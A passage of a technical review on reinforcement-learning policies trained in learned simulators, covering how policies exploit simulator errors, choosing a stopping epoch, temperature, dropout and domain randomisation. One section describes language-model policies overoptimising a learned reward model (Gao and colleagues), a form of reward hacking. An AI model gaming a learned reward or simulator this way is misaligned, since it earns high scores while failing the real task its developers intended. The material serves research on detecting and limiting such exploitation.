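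In a separate control that kept the simulator fixed, Kieto started from a policy that won 53% of its games and trained it for 40 updates in each of two simulators, with two seeds each. The policies trained in an older simulator finished at 49%, a difference from the starting point that could be due to chance. Those trained in a simulator built from more recent policies' games finished at 58%. Forty updates were therefore not too many in either simulator under that training recipe, although the unmodified runs had collapsed after about five.

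Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) cover far more tasks in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks, most of them with simulated robots, using three seeds and a million environment steps for each. The "real" environment in these benchmarks is ordinary simulation software, which the learned simulator imitates. An *active* agent collected its own experience. A *passive* agent got all of the active agent's recordings from the start but could not add to them. Every 5,000 steps, the experimenters tested each policy in four episodes in the real environment.

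On average, the passive agents ended up worse than the active ones. In some tasks, including one where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the passive agent learned faster at first because it already had recordings of success, but its score declined in the second half of training. The paper plots this decline but doesn't report its size.

This doesn't prove that the policy trained for too long, because a passive agent's simulator also keeps training on the same recordings. In the pick-and-place task, the simulator's error on the policy's real rollouts rose as the score declined, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the simulator was overfitting. To separate the two processes, they gave new policies the active agent's finished simulator and froze it. These policies still did worse than the active agent, by an amount that varied with the task, so the policy's own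 training accounts for part of the loss. But this comparison doesn't show whether the new policies declined from their own peak, and the best stopping epoch depends on that.

DreamerV3 includes a *critic*, a network that learns from simulated rollouts to predict the return from each state. In the study, the passive agents' critics overestimated the real return throughout training. This overestimation affected the passive agent less in a task where a four-legged robot runs. An engineer who stopped that run because of the gap between predicted and real return might have given up a good policy.

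The passive agents roughly matched the active agents when they collected 2,000 steps of their own real experience after every 20,000 steps of training, which added 10% to their data. A tenth of that amount gave unstable results. In several tasks the score rose and fell repeatedly, perhaps because each batch of new data corrected the simulator for a while before overfitting returned. When the score has many local peaks like this, stopping at the first fall would be premature.

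An adaptive version did as well with less data. It divided the simulator's error on the policy's latest real rollouts by its error on stored ones, and collected more experience whenever the ratio passed 1.35. This added 5.67% more data on average, ranging from none in two tasks to 20% in another. These figures exclude the real episodes needed to calculate the ratio. At four episodes every 5,000 steps, the checks could use several hundred thousand steps over a full run, far more than the adaptive version saved. Chen and colleagues note that checking less often would reduce this number.

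### Robots and language agents

Published results for robot policies trained in video-generation models often compare different policies instead of following one through training. *WoVR+* (2026), a separate paper from the earlier *WoVR*, tested two policies on each of three tasks, running each policy 120 times per task in the learned simulator and 120 times on a real robot. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 across policies with different designs and training data, using 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy.

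These results are evidence that virtual scores can be informative. They don't establish that the scores remain reliable as training continues, because the policies had not trained against the simulator that scored them. *WoVR+* made its comparison before any reinforcement learning in the simulator. Policies that differ widely are also easier to rank than successive copies of one policy. The rank correlation in *WoVR+* was 0.94 across six results, so the simulator swapped two neighbours in the ranking, and choosing a stopping epoch requires telling neighbours apart.

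Some robot studies report gains from training in a learned simulator. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that World-Gymnast, which used reinforcement learning in a video model, improved policies beyond what imitation or training in conventional simulation software had achieved. The survey still names exploitation of the simulator as the central risk. A better final policy shows that training helped overall, but an earlier copy of the policy might have performed even better.

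A second survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), describes how the World-VLA-Loop system sends the updated policy's rollouts back to the simulator for training. The survey's reason is that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured that decline for language agents playing text games. The agent uses a simulator to compare candidate actions by their estimated chance of leading to success. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest estimated differences agreed with the outcomes 88–93% of the time if the simulator kept learning from new play. With a fixed simulator, the figure was 53–64%, not much better than chance. Both figures come from a single seed. They measure the accuracy of the simulator's comparisons, and a gate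 reduces the influence of unreliable ones, so the agent's real score may not have fallen by a similar amount.

### Runs with no visible decline

Ha's long Take Cover run is sometimes taken as a reason for optimism about training time. It gained little between generation 200 and its end near generation 1,800, a period that added about 1.6 million virtual rollouts. If exploitation always grew with training, there was ample time for it to appear in this run.

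But the plot of that run contains only virtual scores, and the real scores could have been flat, rising or falling while the virtual ones stayed flat. The controller supplied with the code should average more than 900 steps in the real game, which rules out a collapse in that controller but doesn't show whether generation 200 or generation 600 would have done better.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and real returns during training to test whether the policy was exploiting the simulator. Their method starts from the actions that a policy suggests, adjusts them to increase the predicted return over a short horizon, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new real observation. On Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor must swing a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted and real returns differed only slightly over three seeds with ten test episodes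 each. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the simulator. An earlier check on MBPO, another method that relies on short virtual rollouts, gave a similar result.

The horizon in this version of *Dream-MPC* was 15 steps, compared with 1,400 in Kieto's game and up to 2,100 in Take Cover. Replanning after every action also gives errors little time to accumulate. Spieler and Behnke offer both explanations and caution that the simulator may be less accurate in other environments. The finished agents also did poorly on the test task, averaging 147 points out of a possible 1,000.

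In the same paper, Spieler and Behnke found that performance fell in some environments when they lengthened the planning horizon or adjusted the actions more times before each move. They suggest that an inaccurate simulator may be the cause. This is overfitting within a single decision, and tracking the policy's average return over training might not reveal it.

### A measured curve for learned rewards

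The best quantitative description of how the virtual score rises while the real score falls comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied policies trained against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large, 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained the policy against one of these. This let them compare two scores throughout training: the *proxy* score from the small model, which corresponds to the virtual score, and the *gold* score from the large one, which corresponds to the real score.

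The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the gold curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data and the starting policy has a score of zero. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Writing $x$ for $d/d^*$, the distance as a multiple of the best distance, the formula becomes

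$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \ln x)$$

A policy that stops at half the best distance gets 85% of the possible gain. One that continues to twice the best distance keeps only 61%, and at about 2.7 times the whole gain is lost, so stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late. In these experiments, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the percentages also apply approximately to half and twice the best epoch. They are calculated from the fitted curve, not measured separately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails close to the starting point.

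Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the peak is higher and further out. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this result is sensitive to their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

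Gao and colleagues also separate the second pattern from the third. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. They attribute most of the observed fall to policies that move beyond the reward model's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise defines overoptimisation as the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. By that definition, the AntMaze preprint shows no overoptimisation, although the gap is very large.

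The parallel with simulators is limited because these experiments used a learned reward, whereas a learned simulator has learned dynamics. A language model's answer is real and only its grade is wrong. In a learned simulator, the steps themselves can be wrong, and an error in one affects those that follow. There is no evidence that the real score in such a simulator follows Gao and colleagues' formula. Even the horizontal axis would be unusable for a controller like the one in Take Cover, because it always chooses the same action in the same situation. The KL divergence between two such controllers is infinite if they choose differently in any situation they encounter.

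## Setting the simulator's randomness before training

Scoring saved policies in both environments reveals a decline only after it has begun. An experimenter can also try to prevent a decline by making the simulator more random before policy training starts. The Take Cover controller's tricks depended on the simulator responding in a particular way, such as by making a fireball fade when the player moved. If the response varies between attempts, the trick brings less reward.

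Added randomness disrupts long tricks the most. Suppose a trick takes 50 steps, and at each step the simulator has a 99% chance of producing the outcome the trick needs. The whole trick then works in 61% of attempts. If added randomness lowers the chance per step to 95%, it works in only 8%. Dodging is disrupted less, because a player who can see the fireball can correct the next move.

### How temperature works

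The Take Cover simulator uses a separate mixture of five Gaussians for each of the 64 numbers in the next latent vector. Each Gaussian has a centre, a variance $\sigma^2$ and a weight, and the five weights add up to 1. To draw a number, the program picks one Gaussian at random according to the weights, then draws a value from it.

The network produces the weights from raw scores called *logits*. It exponentiates them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The temperature, $\tau$, changes both the logits and the variances. Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, had already used the rule in a network that draws pictures one pen stroke at a time:

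$$\text{logit}_k \to \frac{\text{logit}_k}{\tau}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 \to \tau\,\sigma_k^2$$

*Sketch RNN*, an annotated implementation of that network, applies the same rule by multiplying each standard deviation by $\sqrt{\tau}$. For drawing, Ha and Eck typically kept $\tau$ between 0 and 1. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the network comes to draw only the most likely stroke.

Dividing the logits by $\tau$ has the effect of raising each weight $w_k$ to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescaling:

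$$w_k(\tau) = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}}$$

As a simplified case, take a mixture of just two Gaussians, one for "fireball" with a weight of 10% and one for "no fireball" with a weight of 90%. The chance of a fireball at each step is then $1/(1+9^{1/\tau})$:

| Temperature | Chance of a fireball per step | Average wait for a fireball | Standard deviation of each Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
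| 0.10 | 3 in 10 billion | 3.5 billion steps | 32% of the learned value |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 82 steps | 71% |
| 1.00 | 10% | 10 steps | 100% |
| 1.15 | 12.9% | 7.8 steps | 107% |
| 1.30 | 15.6% | 6.4 steps | 114% |

At a temperature of 0.10, only about one full-length rollout in 1.7 million would contain a fireball. Training for 200 generations involves about 205,000 rollouts, so the policy would probably never have to dodge anything. This is why the monsters in Ha and Schmidhuber's lowest-temperature simulator never fired. Its samples came from the dominant Gaussians and never from the ones in which fireballs form.

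At temperatures above 1, the rarest events gain the most probability relative to their original weight. At a temperature of 1.30, an event with a weight of 10% becomes about 1.6 times as likely, and one with a weight of 1% becomes about 2.8 times as likely.

*How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen, 2019) found something close to a "fireball" Gaussian in the real network, although no Gaussian is labelled that way. Ellefsen and colleagues trained five simulators of this type on Take Cover and ran each for ten rollouts of 1,000 steps with random actions. For each rollout, they identified the Gaussian that most often had the highest weight when a fireball appeared. That Gaussian accounted for a larger share of the fireballs than of all frames. Choosing the Gaussian and measuring its share in the same rollout exaggerates the difference somewhat, because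 one Gaussian will always stand out by chance. The paper also treats the two halves of the temperature rule as separate settings, so an experimenter could make fireballs more frequent without blurring their positions.

Temperature does not directly affect when the player dies in this simulator, because the 50% cut-off involves no random draw. Death is unlikely at any single step, and Ha and Schmidhuber found the cut-off more stable than drawing death at random. If the network predicts a 0.1% chance of death at every step, no player ever dies under the cut-off, but 63% die within 1,000 steps under random draws.

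### Take Cover at five temperatures

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rollouts of the real game. The ± figures are standard deviations across rollouts, and the last column subtracts the real score from the virtual one:

| Temperature | Virtual score | Real score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
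| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

The two highest virtual scores belong to the two worst controllers. Choosing the temperature by virtual score would mean picking 0.10, whose controller did no better in the real game than a random policy. Virtual scores at different temperatures are not comparable, because changing the temperature changes the difficulty of the game. At 0.10 nobody shoots, so surviving 2,086 steps there takes less skill than surviving 918 steps at 1.15.

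At a temperature of 0.50, the controller also survived almost to the limit, although the simplified case has a fireball every 82 steps. Fireballs in the actual simulator were probably rarer to begin with, or needed several latent numbers to change together. An event with a weight of 1% would occur about once in 9,800 steps at 0.50, which fits the score much better.

The real score is highest at a temperature of 1.15. It is 224 steps higher than at 1.00, a difference of about three standard errors, and about six standard errors higher than at 1.30, so luck in the test rollouts is unlikely to explain the peak. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because each row appears to describe a single controller, and a second training run at the same temperature might have produced a better or worse one.

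Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, state in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their standard controller, apparently trained without temperature adjustment, averaged 849 steps in the real game, close to the 868 in the table. The result they could not reproduce therefore seems to be the benefit of raising the temperature above 1, but they don't report their scores at those temperatures. Their method also decides whether the agent dies by a random draw instead of the 50% cut-off, which could have changed the result if their temperature tests did the same.

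A small replication suggests how much training runs can differ. cybertronai's *world-models-vizdoom-dream* rebuilds the experiment on a five-by-five grid with one falling fireball and a limit of 60 steps. Its simulator makes a single prediction at each step, so it adds Gaussian noise to the predicted latent vector instead of using a temperature. With noise, controllers from five random seeds survived between 25 and 51 steps in the real game, compared with an average of 23 for a random policy and 57 for controllers trained in the real game. cybertronai reports that without noise the skill doesn't transfer to the real game, but gives no scores. If Take Cover controllers varied as much in proportion, one controller at each temperature would not be enough to show that 1.15 is better than 1.00.

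At a temperature of 1.30, the average score in the real environment falls to 753, just above the 750-step target, but the scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the controller's strategy as less risky, but they also conclude that too high a temperature makes the simulator too difficult to learn in. The steadier controller could still be the better choice where an early failure would do serious harm.

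Without scores by generation, the table can't show whether a higher temperature moves the best stopping epoch.

Choosing the temperature of 1.15 from this table also required running the real game. The five tests used 500 rollouts and about 310,000 real steps, roughly 15% of the about 2.1 million steps in the original recordings. No controller trained on those steps, but the choice of temperature depended on them.

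### Domain randomisation and dropout

In *domain randomisation*, a technique from robotics, an engineer trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different lighting, textures or friction, in the hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with reality. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) tested the idea with Dreamer, a family of methods that train policies in learned simulators. In a pole-balancing task, an agent trained with poles of various lengths did significantly better than one trained with a single length, especially on lengths outside the training range. The experimenters varied the environment that the simulator learned from. Varying a finished learned simulator is harder, because a neural network has no setting for friction or pole length.

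Wellmer and Kwok create the variation with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Engineers normally use dropout while a network learns, to reduce overfitting, and turn it off afterwards. Wellmer and Kwok leave it on while the policy trains. Each *mask*, or set of switched-off units, turns the simulator into a slightly different one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the recurrent network with dropout, switching off each input or hidden unit with a probability of 5%. One mask lasts for a whole recorded sequence.
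2. Train the policy in the simulator with CMA-ES. Draw a new mask at every simulated step, now with a probability of 10%.
3. Every 25 generations, re-score the best controller over 1,024 new virtual rollouts.
4. After 2,000 generations, take the controller with the highest re-scored average and test it in the real environment with dropout off.

The masks never cover the action, because a zero in its place might itself mean an action, such as moving left.

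The last two steps let the program return a controller from any of 80 checks, not just the final one. The selection uses no real rollouts, but it relies on the virtual score, so it works only if the added variation keeps the simulator's ranking of controllers close to the real one.

*Monte Carlo dropout*, a better-known technique, also uses many masks but averages their predictions. Suppose a fireball goes left under half the masks and right under the other half. The average puts the fireball in the middle, so the policy learns to avoid something that none of the masks predicted. With a new mask at every step, the policy meets both kinds of outcome and has to handle them. Averaging also leaves one simulator with fixed errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

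Wellmer and Kwok compared these methods in Take Cover and in car racing. The racing simulator learned mostly from the driving of an expert policy that averaged 885 points. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's racing controller, these controllers trained entirely in the learned simulator. The table gives real scores, averaged over 1,000 rollouts for Take Cover and 100 for a version of the racing game with a simplified reward:

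| How the policy trained | Take Cover | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy, no training | 210 | −50 |
| Ordinary simulator | 849 | 399 |
| Average over masks | 798 | −56 |
| New mask at every step | 933 | 625 |
| New mask at every rollout | 786 | 601 |
| New mask at every step, but no dropout while the simulator learned | 339 | −43 |
| Dropout only while the simulator learned | – | −36 |
| Gaussian noise with variance 0.01 | – | 455 |
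| Gaussian noise with variance 1 | – | 147 |
| Two simulators, one per rollout | – | 398 |
| Two simulators, switching at every step | – | −78 |

Using a new mask at every step raised the real score by about 10% in Take Cover and by 57% in car racing, from 388 to 610 on the unmodified game. As in the temperature table, these figures are for the best controller from each condition, and the spread between training runs is unknown.

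Dropout improved the real scores without improving the simulator's predictions. In Take Cover, the simulator's error on held-out recordings was the same with and without dropout training. In car racing, dropout training raised the error from 3.10 to 3.57. With dropout off during policy training, a controller trained in that less accurate simulator scored −36. Turning dropout on made the predictions even worse, but the real score rose until the dropout rate reached somewhere between 10% and 20%. Wellmer and Kwok suggest that at higher rates the dropout masks change the task itself. This probably also happened when they applied masks to a network trained without them.

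Adding plain noise to the latent vector also worked best at a moderate setting, as in the temperature table. A small amount gave a modest gain in car racing, while a large amount removed most of the controller's skill.

The discouraging two-simulator results depend on the controller's inputs. This controller takes the simulator's hidden state as input, and the same number in that state can mean different things in two separately trained networks. Switching networks at every step also passes one network's memory to another that cannot use it. Two simulators are also a very small ensemble. The results are therefore weak evidence about ensembles that give the policy ordinary observations, or about using disagreement between simulators to decide when to stop training.

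### Why recorded data may not reveal the best setting

Wellmer and Kwok found the limit on the dropout rate by testing controllers in the real environments, so their method has the same hidden drawback as tuning the temperature. For conventional simulation software, *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) describes an alternative called DROPO, which starts with recordings of a real robot. It replays the recorded actions in the software and fits the distribution of the physical settings to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Policy training starts only after that, with the fitted amount of variation.

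The same approach would probably not choose a useful temperature for a learned simulator, because the simulator's probabilities were already fitted to the recordings at a temperature of 1. If those probabilities are accurate on new recordings from the same source, raising the temperature to 1.15 lowers the probability the simulator assigns to them, so the method would return a value near 1. Measured results for dropout show the same conflict. Prediction error was lowest at a dropout rate of zero, but the best real scores came at a higher rate.

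DROPO's variation represents uncertainty about the robot's physical settings, which recordings help to estimate. Raising the temperature instead guards against a policy that exploits the simulator, and recordings of some other policy contain little information about how high the temperature should be.

### Random noise and variation between simulators

Wellmer and Kwok overstate the difference between temperature and masks when they argue that a raised temperature still produces only one environment, whereas their masks can produce more than a million in each generation. When the program draws each mask independently, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, including the network's memory, and the action, so the masks are mathematically equivalent to one simulator with more randomness. The two methods do add different forms of randomness, since temperature applies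 one fixed rule to every mixture, while a mask changes the prediction more in some situations than in others.

Keeping one mask for a whole rollout produces a true collection of simulators. In Take Cover, this did worse than the ordinary simulator, by a larger margin than chance in the test rollouts would explain. In car racing, it did much better than the ordinary simulator and about as well as using a new mask at every step. Variation between simulators is therefore not necessarily better than noise.

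In principle, though, it can prevent a type of exploitation that noise does not. The maze simulator, for example, wrongly lets a player walk through a wall. If a random slip spoils one move in ten, the shortcut still works most of the time and is still faster than the permitted route. But if the policy trains in five simulators and only one has the gap, heading for the gap gets it stuck in the other four, so the shortcut is no longer worth taking.

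This protection fails when all the simulators make the same mistake. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes *model bias*, a systematic error that occurs even in familiar situations, from *distribution shift*, in which the policy reaches states unlike those in the recordings. Separately trained simulators often make different predictions about unfamiliar states, so varying the simulator can make a policy less likely to rely on any one simulator's predictions. But simulators trained on the same incomplete data may share the same bias.

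*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes such a case with a four-legged walking robot. The audit rebuilt the simulator from 10,000 rows of recorded data with no falls. Policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulator. The simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, but the failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a policy from the simulator's original developers did.

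The audit then built a simulator with five prediction heads, all trained on the same data. One policy trained in it stood still, which avoided falls but failed at the task, and another fell in every episode. The five-head simulator now predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, whereas before it had missed falls. In both cases, a policy could not learn which movements cause a fall.

A higher temperature would not have produced the missing falls either. It only rescales probabilities the network has already learned, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. At a temperature of 1.30, an event with a probability of one in a million would become about 24 times as likely, but would still occur only about once in 41,000 steps.

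Some recent systems add other kinds of variation or correct the simulator with new data. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) hides randomly chosen camera images while the simulator learns, always leaving at least one visible, whereas Wellmer and Kwok's masks change the simulator's predictions during policy training. Kieto reports that a policy trained only in the simulator won nothing in the battle-arena game. Kieto and World-VLA-Loop both retrain the simulator on new recordings. These can add events missing from its earlier training data, such as the robot's falls, which neither temperature nor dropout can provide.

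The temperature rule also needs a simulator that outputs adjustable probabilities. Wellmer and Kwok cite GameGAN, a game simulator that generates images, as one that doesn't output them. Many newer video simulators use *diffusion*, which produces each frame by removing noise from a random image over several passes, so they have no mixture weights to adjust. Dropout could in principle work in any neural network, but a rate that suits a small recurrent network may be wrong for a large video model. Wellmer and Kwok expect the useful range of dropout rates to depend heavily on the network and the environment.

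## How the best stopping epoch moves as the simulator becomes less predictable

The 2018 table gives Take Cover scores at five temperatures but doesn't break them down by generation, so an engineer who raises the temperature can't tell from it whether to train for longer.

Which way the best stopping epoch moves probably depends on why the simulator has become less predictable. Injected randomness tends to delay the peak in the real score, while greater model error tends to bring it forward. Both tendencies have exceptions, and nobody appears to have measured either directly.

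### Why randomness and error push in opposite directions

Randomness makes good behaviour less reliable in the simulator. A controller that dodges well may still die when a fireball swerves, so its average score stands out less from other controllers' scores, and useful learning takes more generations. Randomness also makes exploits less reliable, especially long ones, and a trick that rarely works takes longer to find. If skill and exploits both develop more slowly, the score in the real environment peaks later.

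Too much randomness can leave a policy little to learn, as Ha and Schmidhuber concluded about high temperatures in Take Cover. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports a similar problem without a learned simulator. Of the training changes it tested, adding noise to every rollout did the most damage. Mixing clean and noisy rollouts worked better, as did making the noise harder to cope with as training went on. If a policy can learn only a little, its real score may peak early, or the peak may be too low to notice.

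Randomness can also make selection depend more on luck. When the noise is in the rewards, more rollouts can compensate. In the bound that Timor and colleagues prove, doubling the number of rollouts offsets a doubling of the noise variance. This result doesn't fully apply to temperature, because temperature changes the states that the policy reaches and therefore the average return itself.

In Take Cover, raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.30 made the virtual scores less variable, cutting the standard error of a 16-rollout average from about 173 steps to 67. This may not have made selection easier, because the differences between candidates may have shrunk too.

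As the simulator's error grows, the policy has more ways to exploit it and can gain more reward by doing so. A search over the controller's weights is then likely to find an exploit sooner, perhaps before the policy has learned much useful behavior. If the error removes the challenge entirely, for example because the simulated monsters never fire, the best policy may be the initial one.

Temperature changes both the simulator's randomness and its error. In Take Cover, raising the temperature to 1.00 made the simulator both more random and more accurate, while raising it further reduces accuracy somewhat. The best stopping epoch could therefore move later as the temperature rises to some point, then earlier as it rises further.

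### A model with two processes

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Its curves are assumed, not fitted to any experiment. Useful learning raises the real score by up to $G$ points, and exploitation lowers it by up to $C$ points. Each process starts quickly and then levels off. The real score after $n$ epochs, measured from the starting policy's score, is

$$R(n) = G\left(1-e^{-n/a}\right) - C\left(1-e^{-n/b}\right)$$

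The constants $a$ and $b$ set the pace: after $a$ epochs, 63% of the useful learning is complete, and after $b$ epochs, 63% of the damage. In the simulator, exploitation adds up to $E$ points instead of costing $C$:

$$V(n) = G\left(1-e^{-n/a}\right) + E\left(1-e^{-n/b}\right)$$

The virtual score always rises. The real score peaks when useful learning adds points exactly as fast as exploitation removes them:

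$$\frac{G}{a}\,e^{-n/a} = \frac{C}{b}\,e^{-n/b}$$

Dividing both sides by $(C/b)\,e^{-n/a}$ and taking logarithms gives the best stopping epoch:

$$n^* = \frac{ab}{b-a}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{Gb}{Ca}\right)$$

This peak exists only if $b > a$ and $Gb > Ca$. If $Gb > Ca$, useful learning is faster than exploitation at the start, so the real score rises at first. If $b > a$, exploitation continues after most of the useful learning is over, so the score later falls. If $b > a$ but $Gb \le Ca$, the real score falls from the first epoch, so the best stopping epoch is zero.

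Here are three invented simulators, all with $G = 900$:

| Simulator | $a$ | $b$ | $C$ | Best stopping epoch | Real score at the peak | Real score in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 400 | 600 | 142 | 668 | 300 |
| More injected randomness | 80 | 1,200 | 400 | 302 | 790 | 500 |
| Less accurate | 50 | 150 | 800 | 91 | 390 | 100 |

With $E = 300$, the ordinary simulator's virtual score is 937 at the epoch where the real score peaks at 668. After that, the virtual score keeps climbing towards 1,200 while the real score falls towards 300. The peak epoch depends on $C$, which doesn't affect the virtual curve, so even someone who could work out $G$, $a$, $E$ and $b$ perfectly from that curve would not know when to stop.

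The next table starts from the ordinary simulator and changes one value at a time:

| Change | Best stopping epoch | Real score at the peak | Real score in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 668 | 300 |
| Slower useful learning ($a$ = 80) | 201 | 590 | 300 |
| Slower exploitation ($b$ = 1,200) | 187 | 792 | 300 |
| Less harmful exploits ($C$ = 400) | 165 | 732 | 500 |
| Faster exploitation ($b$ = 150) | 113 | 489 | 300 |
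| More harmful exploits ($C$ = 800) | 126 | 611 | 100 |
| Less skill to gain ($G$ = 600) | 119 | 390 | 0 |

A later peak can be higher or lower, so a delay caused by added randomness doesn't establish that the randomness helped. When useful learning slows down, the peak moves from epoch 142 to 201 and drops by 78 points, because exploitation does more damage before the policy has learned the task. When exploitation slows down, the peak also comes later but is 124 points higher.

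The bottom row shows how too much randomness could make the peak come earlier. Suppose the randomness slows useful learning to $a = 80$ and also reduces $G$, the skill the policy can gain. When $G$ falls to about 500, the two effects cancel and the peak returns to epoch 142. If $G$ falls further, the peak comes before epoch 142.

As exploitation gets faster, with $b$ falling from 400, the peak moves earlier only until $b$ is roughly twice $a$, and then it moves later again. At $b = 60$ the peak comes at about epoch 176 but is only 5 points above the limit. Exploitation has done most of its damage by then, so training longer loses little.

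The model treats skill and exploitation as separate, although the same weights produce both. It also assumes that exploitation does damage fastest at the start, so it can't represent an exploit that the policy can use only after it becomes skilled enough. The sudden collapse of Kieto's battle-arena policies looks more like the late discovery of such an exploit.

### What experiments have measured

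Whether the best stopping epoch moves earlier or later has to be inferred from how training works and from experiments that measured something similar. Settling the question would require measuring the real score by epoch at several temperatures, noise levels or dropout rates in a learned simulator. We found no such measurement in papers, theses or reproductions of the Take Cover work, though one may exist.

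cybertronai's small grid version of Take Cover comes closest. In one run of 100 training iterations, with noise of 0.15, the program tested the policy in the real game every five iterations. The virtual score levelled off at 40 steps, the longest rollout the simulator allowed. The real score was above the random policy's for most of the run and reached 53 steps at the last iteration, so there was no lasting decline. But each test used only five rollouts, which gives a standard error of about 7 steps, and there is no matching curve for any other noise level.

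Wellmer and Kwok nearly collected the missing data. Each of their runs produced 80 leading controllers, but in the real game they tested only the one with the best virtual score. Testing all 80 there at each dropout rate would have shown whether the peak in real score moved. Their published scores also omit the generation that the winning controller came from.

#### Temperature sweeps without epochs

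Parker, Alabed and Yoneki (2022), in *RLFlow*, tested ten temperatures. Their policy rearranges the calculations inside a neural network to make it run faster, and its real score is the percentage reduction in running time. The simulator was of the same general design as the one for Take Cover. For BERT, a language network, the results were:

| Temperature | Virtual score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
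| 0.10 | 6.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.50 | 7.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.00 | 8.9% | 55.8% |
| 1.20 | 9.9% | 57.0% |
| 1.50 | 10.2% | 58.2% |
| 1.75 | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| 2.00 | 9.7% | 46.1% |
| 2.50 | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| 3.00 | 10.4% | 51.3% |

As in Take Cover, the best temperature was somewhat above 1. The evidence for that is weak, because 1.50 beat 1.00 by only about one standard error, even assuming the five runs at each temperature were independent. The real score was nearly the same from 0.50 to 1.50, whereas in Take Cover a temperature of 0.50 ruined the controller. The virtual scores were far too low at every setting.

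Training lasted up to 1,000 epochs, and Parker and colleagues plot the simulator's predicted reward over that time. For networks like BERT, the policy found the strategy with the highest predicted reward after about 700 epochs. The plot doesn't include real scores for comparison.

Temperature may hardly matter in some simulators. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes policies for encouraging healthier behaviour that were trained on human responses simulated by a language model. Changing the temperature between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 generally made no clear difference to the policies' performance or to the accuracy of the simulated responses. If a change in temperature barely affects the simulator's behaviour, there is no reason to expect the best stopping epoch to move.

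#### Learning speed in noisy environments

Other experiments plot performance by training step but lack a learned simulator or a comparison with a separate real environment. *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (2024) varied the random error in a policy's movements from zero to three times the level estimated for the laboratory. The policies learned at every noise level, though returns generally fell as noise increased. These returns were measured in the hand-built simulator the policies trained in, so they can't show a decline in real performance caused by exploiting that simulator.

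In *A Tensor Network Implementation of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy learned faster when the real environment was noisy. Its return in the learned model approached the optimum after about nine epochs, compared with 12 when the environment was deterministic, possibly because the noise took the policy through more varied states and so gave the model more to learn from. If $a$ also fell by a quarter, the ordinary simulator's peak would move from epoch 142 to 115. However, this noise was in the real environment and the model kept learning from it, so the effect may not be the same as that of raising the temperature of a finished simulator.

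A slowly rising virtual score may also overstate how much randomness delays learning. *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of hand-built test environments, includes experiments in which randomly disturbing the transitions lowered scores more during training than in later evaluation. A policy can already have learned the skill and still score badly because the training environment is harder.

#### Noise in the observations

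Randomness may fail to disrupt exploits if it is added in the wrong place. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes a test on the video game Boxing, where policies first imitated recorded play and then trained in learned simulators. The experimenters added noise to every observed image but left the simulated transitions deterministic. Training in one of the simulators had improved on the imitated play before the noise was added, but not afterwards.

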